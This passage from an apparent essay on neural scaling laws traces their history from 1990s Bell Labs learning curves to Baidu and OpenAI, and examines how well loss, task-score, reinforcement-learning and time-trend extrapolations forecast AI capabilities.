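A gap between training and test loss opens when a model goes over the same data repeatedly. In the symmetric version of the Bell Labs model, that gap is exactly twice the excess test error. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on datasets of several sizes, and found that the gap was considerably larger than the increase in test loss caused by the shortage of data. They give no factor, so it is unclear whether their result matches the expected factor of two. The gap in such runs also depends on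 when training stops, since the training loss can keep falling after the test loss has begun to rise. The 1993 method works best for a classifier that has finished training and still cannot fit all its training examples.

### Does the best small design stay the best?

Cortes and colleagues warned that the ranking of designs can change as the data grow. Hestness and colleagues came close to the opposite view. Two very different speech recognisers had learning curves with nearly the same exponent (0.299 and 0.296), and across their tasks a better design seemed to lower error by the same percentage at every dataset size, without making the curve steeper. Curves that differ only in this way never cross, so a laboratory could compare designs on small datasets and scale up the best one.

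Much of the conflict comes from whether the number of weights was fixed. At Bell Labs it was fixed for each design, so one curve could flatten early and another could pass below it. The Baidu team enlarged each network as the data grew. When it kept the size fixed, its curves flattened too. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours. Testing those two networks on 100 hours would therefore be of little help in choosing between them for 10,000 hours.

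Even when networks can grow, it is hard to show that two exponents are equal. Hestness and colleagues list exponents of 0.066 for one language model design and 0.070 for another. Over a thousandfold increase in data, that difference changes the loss by almost 3 per cent. Their two-layer and four-layer versions of a single design were only about 1.5 per cent apart, so a difference in exponents small enough to look like noise could reverse the ranking of two models that close. They also caution that the small dataset must be large enough for the power law to hold, but leave open how to tell when it is.

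Later evidence is mixed. Kaplan and colleagues found that the proportions of a transformer hardly matter. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. *Scaling laws literature review*, a survey on the forum LessWrong of work up to 2022, concludes that how loss scales is relatively independent of architecture. It also cites Caballero and colleagues, who found that breaks in a trend are hard to predict from small-scale results. Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures in 2022 and found that the best one could change with scale.

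In *DataDecide* (2025), Ian Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested rankings of training datasets instead of designs. Rankings at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two datasets at 1 billion parameters about 80 per cent of the time. None of the eight extrapolation methods they tried gave better decisions for the same compute. These results favour the naive strategy that Cortes and colleagues criticised. However, the larger models were less than seven times the size of the smaller ones, and being wrong one time in five could be expensive in a large training run.

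### Did the later researchers build on Bell Labs?

The reference lists suggest that modern scaling laws do not descend directly from the Bell Labs work. Hestness and colleagues do not cite the Bell Labs paper. They do cite Amari, Haussler and colleagues, a survey by Vapnik, and the 1992 paper by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby that gave Cortes and colleagues the theory behind their method. Kaplan and colleagues cite none of this early work. The oldest studies of data scaling they cite are from 2001, one by Goodman and the other by Banko and Brill, who used up to a billion words of text to train programs to choose between easily confused words.

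Bell Labs and Baidu therefore drew on some of the same theory, and OpenAI drew on Baidu's research, which Kaplan and colleagues call perhaps the closest to their own. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, had also worked on speech recognition at Baidu. According to Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, he said in a November 2024 podcast that he noticed there in 2014 that models improved with more data, more parameters and longer training.

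Independent discovery is a good enough explanation for the missing citation, although the omission does not prove that nobody had read the 1993 paper. Anyone who plots error against data on logarithmic axes may see a straight line. Novikov points out that the formula β/(1 + β) appeared first in research on assembly and repair work and later in the theory of neural networks, apparently without researchers in either field knowing of the other. Specialists in learning curves did continue to know of the Bell Labs paper, and Schram and colleagues cite it in their 2025 paper as an early example of extrapolating to larger training sets.

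### Who was first?

The answer depends on what counts as a scaling law. If any power law relating performance to experience counts, no AI researcher was the first to find one. Novikov credits the engineer T. Wright, who noticed in 1936 that each doubling of an aircraft factory's total output cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction.

Theory about how classifiers behave as their data grow goes back at least to 1965, when Thomas Cover showed that a linear classifier with d weights can usually fit up to about 2d randomly labelled examples perfectly. In 1972, Donald Foley calculated training error as a function of sample size for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, and compared it with test error. He found training error badly misleading when there were fewer than about three examples per class for each input feature. Both results are important forerunners of the Bell Labs curves,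 but neither is a power law fitted to real data.

Amari has a stronger claim. *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) proves that for any noiseless two-class machine with d parameters, whatever its architecture, a measure of its remaining uncertainty falls as d/n, where n is the number of training examples. The formula therefore already includes both model size and data. But extra parameters make the machine worse, because the theorem assumes that it can already represent the correct rule, so they only give it more to learn. Kaplan and colleagues found instead that larger models do better, even on the same amount of data.

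Cortes and colleagues have a good claim to be the first to use fitted power laws to decide whether a real neural network was worth training in full, though a search of older engineering reports could turn up an earlier example. They did not study how error depends on model size or compute. The Baidu team has the best claim to having shown that power laws hold across many tasks in deep learning. Amodei's recollection of 2014 is weaker evidence for an earlier date because it comes from ten years later. However, a 2016 Baidu paper that he co-wrote reported error rates for different amounts of speech data, and Hestness and colleagues describe the gains as a power law.

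OpenAI usually gets credit for a single formula that relates performance to both data and model size, with larger models doing better. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published a similar formula a few months earlier, in 2019, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge in the OpenAI paper. OpenAI added compute to the analysis, along with a rule for how large a model to train on a given compute budget. DeepMind corrected that rule two years later.

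## Can such curves forecast what AI systems will be able to do?

A company planning a large language model may want to know what loss the model will reach, how well it will do a task such as programming, and what the best systems will be able to do by the time the model is finished. Cortes and colleagues had to predict only the error rate, because that was what their customers cared about. Customers of a language model care about what it can do rather than its loss, so a forecaster also has to predict capability from loss, which is much less reliable than predicting the loss itself.

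### Predicting loss

In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. Its researchers used the Bell Labs formula, a power law plus a constant, with compute in place of training set size. They fitted it to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very close to the actual loss. OpenAI published the prediction only with the result, so outsiders had to take the timing on trust.

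Marin, a project that trains language models in public, registers its forecasts in advance. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of one of its smaller models, the team predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens to within 0.2 per cent. The prediction used 300 times less compute than the training run. In spring 2026 the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters at a time. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the finished model's loss was lower than predicted.

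An error of 0.2 per cent is a little less impressive than it sounds, because much of a language model's loss is a fixed floor that training cannot reduce. If a model has a loss of 2.25 and the floor is 1.69, as in DeepMind's formula, then 0.2 per cent of the total is 0.8 per cent of the part that training can change, which is still very accurate. The approach also works outside language. *Predict before you train*, a 2026 paper on models for particle physics, reports a formula fitted to 136 combinations of model size and compute. The formula predicted the loss of each of five models trained afterwards to within 1 per cent, though they used up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

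*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the uncertainty grows with the distance from the small runs. If the fitted exponent is wrong by 0.005, the removable part of the loss is off by 0.8 per cent after a fivefold extrapolation, like the one for LeNet, by 2.9 per cent after a 300-fold one, and by 4.7 per cent after a 10,000-fold one. Any error in the asymptotic term adds to this, and a change in the training method or the data can move the whole curve.

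The small runs also have to be well tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, count the Bell Labs paper among the early work on predicting large training runs from small ones. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training. With 4 combinations per size there was no visible scaling law, and with 16 the results were too noisy to fit one. With 64 the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

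Small models need careful tuning because fewer settings suit them. About 8 per cent of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore have a 28 per cent chance of finding a good setting for the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance for the larger one. Careless tuning raises the loss of the smallest models most, which makes the curve look too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

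### From loss to task scores

Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the task about 11 per cent of the time, since 0.8^10 is about 0.11. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent per step, it succeeds only 0.1 per cent of the time, so a model that has improved from 30 to 50 per cent would probably still score zero on a test of a hundred such tasks. The scores will therefore stay flat and then rise suddenly, even if the model improves steadily.

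Real tasks are less tidy, because some steps are harder than others and a model may detect its own mistakes. Giving credit for each correct step can reveal progress earlier, but it does not remove every jump. The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall without any improvement on the few words that decide whether an answer is right.

Task scores often do not follow the loss in a regular way. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing results on 46 tasks. On 18 of them (39 per cent), the score improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, it got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

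The trends also depended on details of the experiment. For one test of conversational question answering, the researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text. Which collection looked better depended on whether they measured the loss on ordinary web text or on computer code. A test of common sense gave a clean trend in one set of experiments and an irregular one in another, where the questions had fewer answer choices.

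The 39 per cent figure comes from a single set of experiments, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. It also depends on classing tasks as irregular if their scores jump, even if a different formula could have fit the jump. Some trends may also be missing because the models compared are too similar. On a test of yes-or-no questions, Lourie and colleagues found no trend among models with a narrow range of losses, but a clearer one among models with a wider range.

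There is also good evidence that prediction can work. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they learned from the same data, even when their size and architecture differ. Marin also uses a two-step method to forecast scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics.

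*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) provides the most direct test of forecasts of benchmark accuracy. A power law fitted to smaller runs predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute, with an average error below 3 percentage points. The fit left out all runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing. Leaving them out is sensible because those scores are mostly noise, but it means the method is of little use for predicting when a model will first become able to do something.

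*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) examines how far ahead such curves can forecast. For one group of models on one benchmark, the forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The error then settled at around 10 per cent of the logarithm of the success rate. If the true success rate is 10 per cent, an error of that size gives a forecast between about 8 and 13 per cent. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

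These results are compatible, because forecasts of task scores work well when the models already have some success at the task, the training data stay the same and the extrapolation is fairly short. They work badly for predicting when an ability will first appear, which is often what people most want to know. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast without fixed formulas, partly because scores on some tasks fall before they rise.

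### Reinforcement learning

Companies pretrain most recent language models to predict text, then train them further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The pretraining loss does not measure the effect of RL.

That omission became a practical issue in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that AI developers should use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards, including common limits that a company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The losses, measured on OpenAI's own computer code, were 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes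 Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70.

The typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rises from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the mathematical model, with the next important changes expected at about 50 per cent. Those percentages give no reason to expect new mathematics at 47 per cent rather than at 43. The link between loss and capability comes from observing earlier models, and "transformative" is too vague to test. However, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it fascinating how well the loss still correlates with perceived performance.

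Jared Kaplan, the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objected that it leaves out RL. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the losses of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a general capability index:

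| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score.

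Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much such gains matter over time by comparing models whose weights are public. Among models with the same loss, the capability index still rose about half as fast as it did for the best open models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov thinks it far from certain that this also holds for the leading companies' unpublished models, but if it does, even a perfect forecast of loss would miss about half of the progress.

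Could one extrapolate the gains from RL instead? Researchers have tried two formulas for how a test score rises with the compute, C, spent on RL. One is a straight line when the compute axis is logarithmic. The other is an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, A:

score = R + (A − R)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the starting score, M is the compute at which the score has made half of its gain, and B sets how quickly the score rises. The curve and the straight line can be hard to tell apart. In an invented example, the starting score is 20, the ceiling is 80, M and B both equal 1, and the straight line rises 10 points with each doubling of compute.

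| Compute | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 68 | 70 |
| 8 | 73 | 80 |
| 32 | 78 | 100 |

Between 0.5 and 2, the curves differ by at most 0.2 points, far less than the noise in most tests. At 32, one curve predicts a perfect score, while the other predicts that more than a fifth of the answers will be wrong.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found this problem in real training. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and programming. Both formulas fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly, and the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. The team then continued to step 350, bringing total compute to nearly twice that used for the fit. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line.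 The other model's scores began to level off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

Forecasts at this distance were good for mathematics with either formula, but less dependable for programming and planning. In an earlier study, Khatri and colleagues (2025) had successfully extrapolated the S-shaped curve to longer runs. Cheng and colleagues point out that those tests used only problems of the same kind as the training problems. They also derived both formulas from a simplified model of RL, as approximations that hold over a limited range, so a good fit within that range is poor evidence that either formula holds beyond it.

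The ceiling is the hardest part of the curve to check, as the asymptotic error was in learning curves. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) fitted the S-shaped curve to the share of about 3,300 mathematical problems that a model had proved. When they dropped half the data points at random, the fitted ceiling moved by only 1.1 per cent. This suggests that noise was a minor problem, but the test cannot show whether the formula has the right shape, and the team notes that nobody can observe the true ceiling. Even a correct ceiling applies only to the training method used to produce the data. The team's new method, in which the model also invents easier practice problems, passed the fitted ceiling for ordinary RL in fewer than 80 rounds.

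### Trends over time

Forecasts of what the best systems will do by a given date usually extend a trend over calendar time. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, produces a prominent one by measuring how long a task, timed by how long it takes a skilled person, AI can complete with a given success rate. At an 80 per cent success rate, a "time horizon" of three hours means that the system succeeds at four out of five three-hour tasks.

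Such a measure can rise more steadily than a test score. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong in each hour's worth of work. It will complete 80 per cent of tasks that are about 4.4 hours long. If the chance of going wrong halves, the horizon doubles to 8.8 hours. The horizon can keep doubling in this way, while a test score cannot rise above 100 per cent.

But a steady trend over time differs from a learning curve. The Bell Labs researchers chose the training set size and then measured the error, whereas next year's position on METR's graph depends on how much companies invest in chips and data centres, and on whether researchers find better methods. The trend can bend when either changes, even if every scaling law that relates loss to compute still holds.

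OpenAI's losses bent in this way. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the losses fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong within months, even though it rested on more than three years of quite regular data. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help to show how much of the change came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

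Most forecasts of AI capabilities have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI researchers came closer but also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a little. Most forecasters expected METR's 80 per cent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's own prediction of six hours was on track in October.

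Todd's predictions were much less accurate for FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, but it reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

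Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as if they rose linearly, though a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can be as large a step as one from 10 to 20. Anyone who extrapolates a learning curve also has to choose which stretch of data to fit and on what scale.

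The forecasts that Todd scored are not independent tests, because one unexpected acceleration could make many of them too slow at once. Some forecasts were also too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress towards systems that surpass people at everything. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put actual progress on the scenario's numerical measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had co-written the scenario, later raised this to about 75 per cent. At that pace, a development that the scenario placed a year away would take 16 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.
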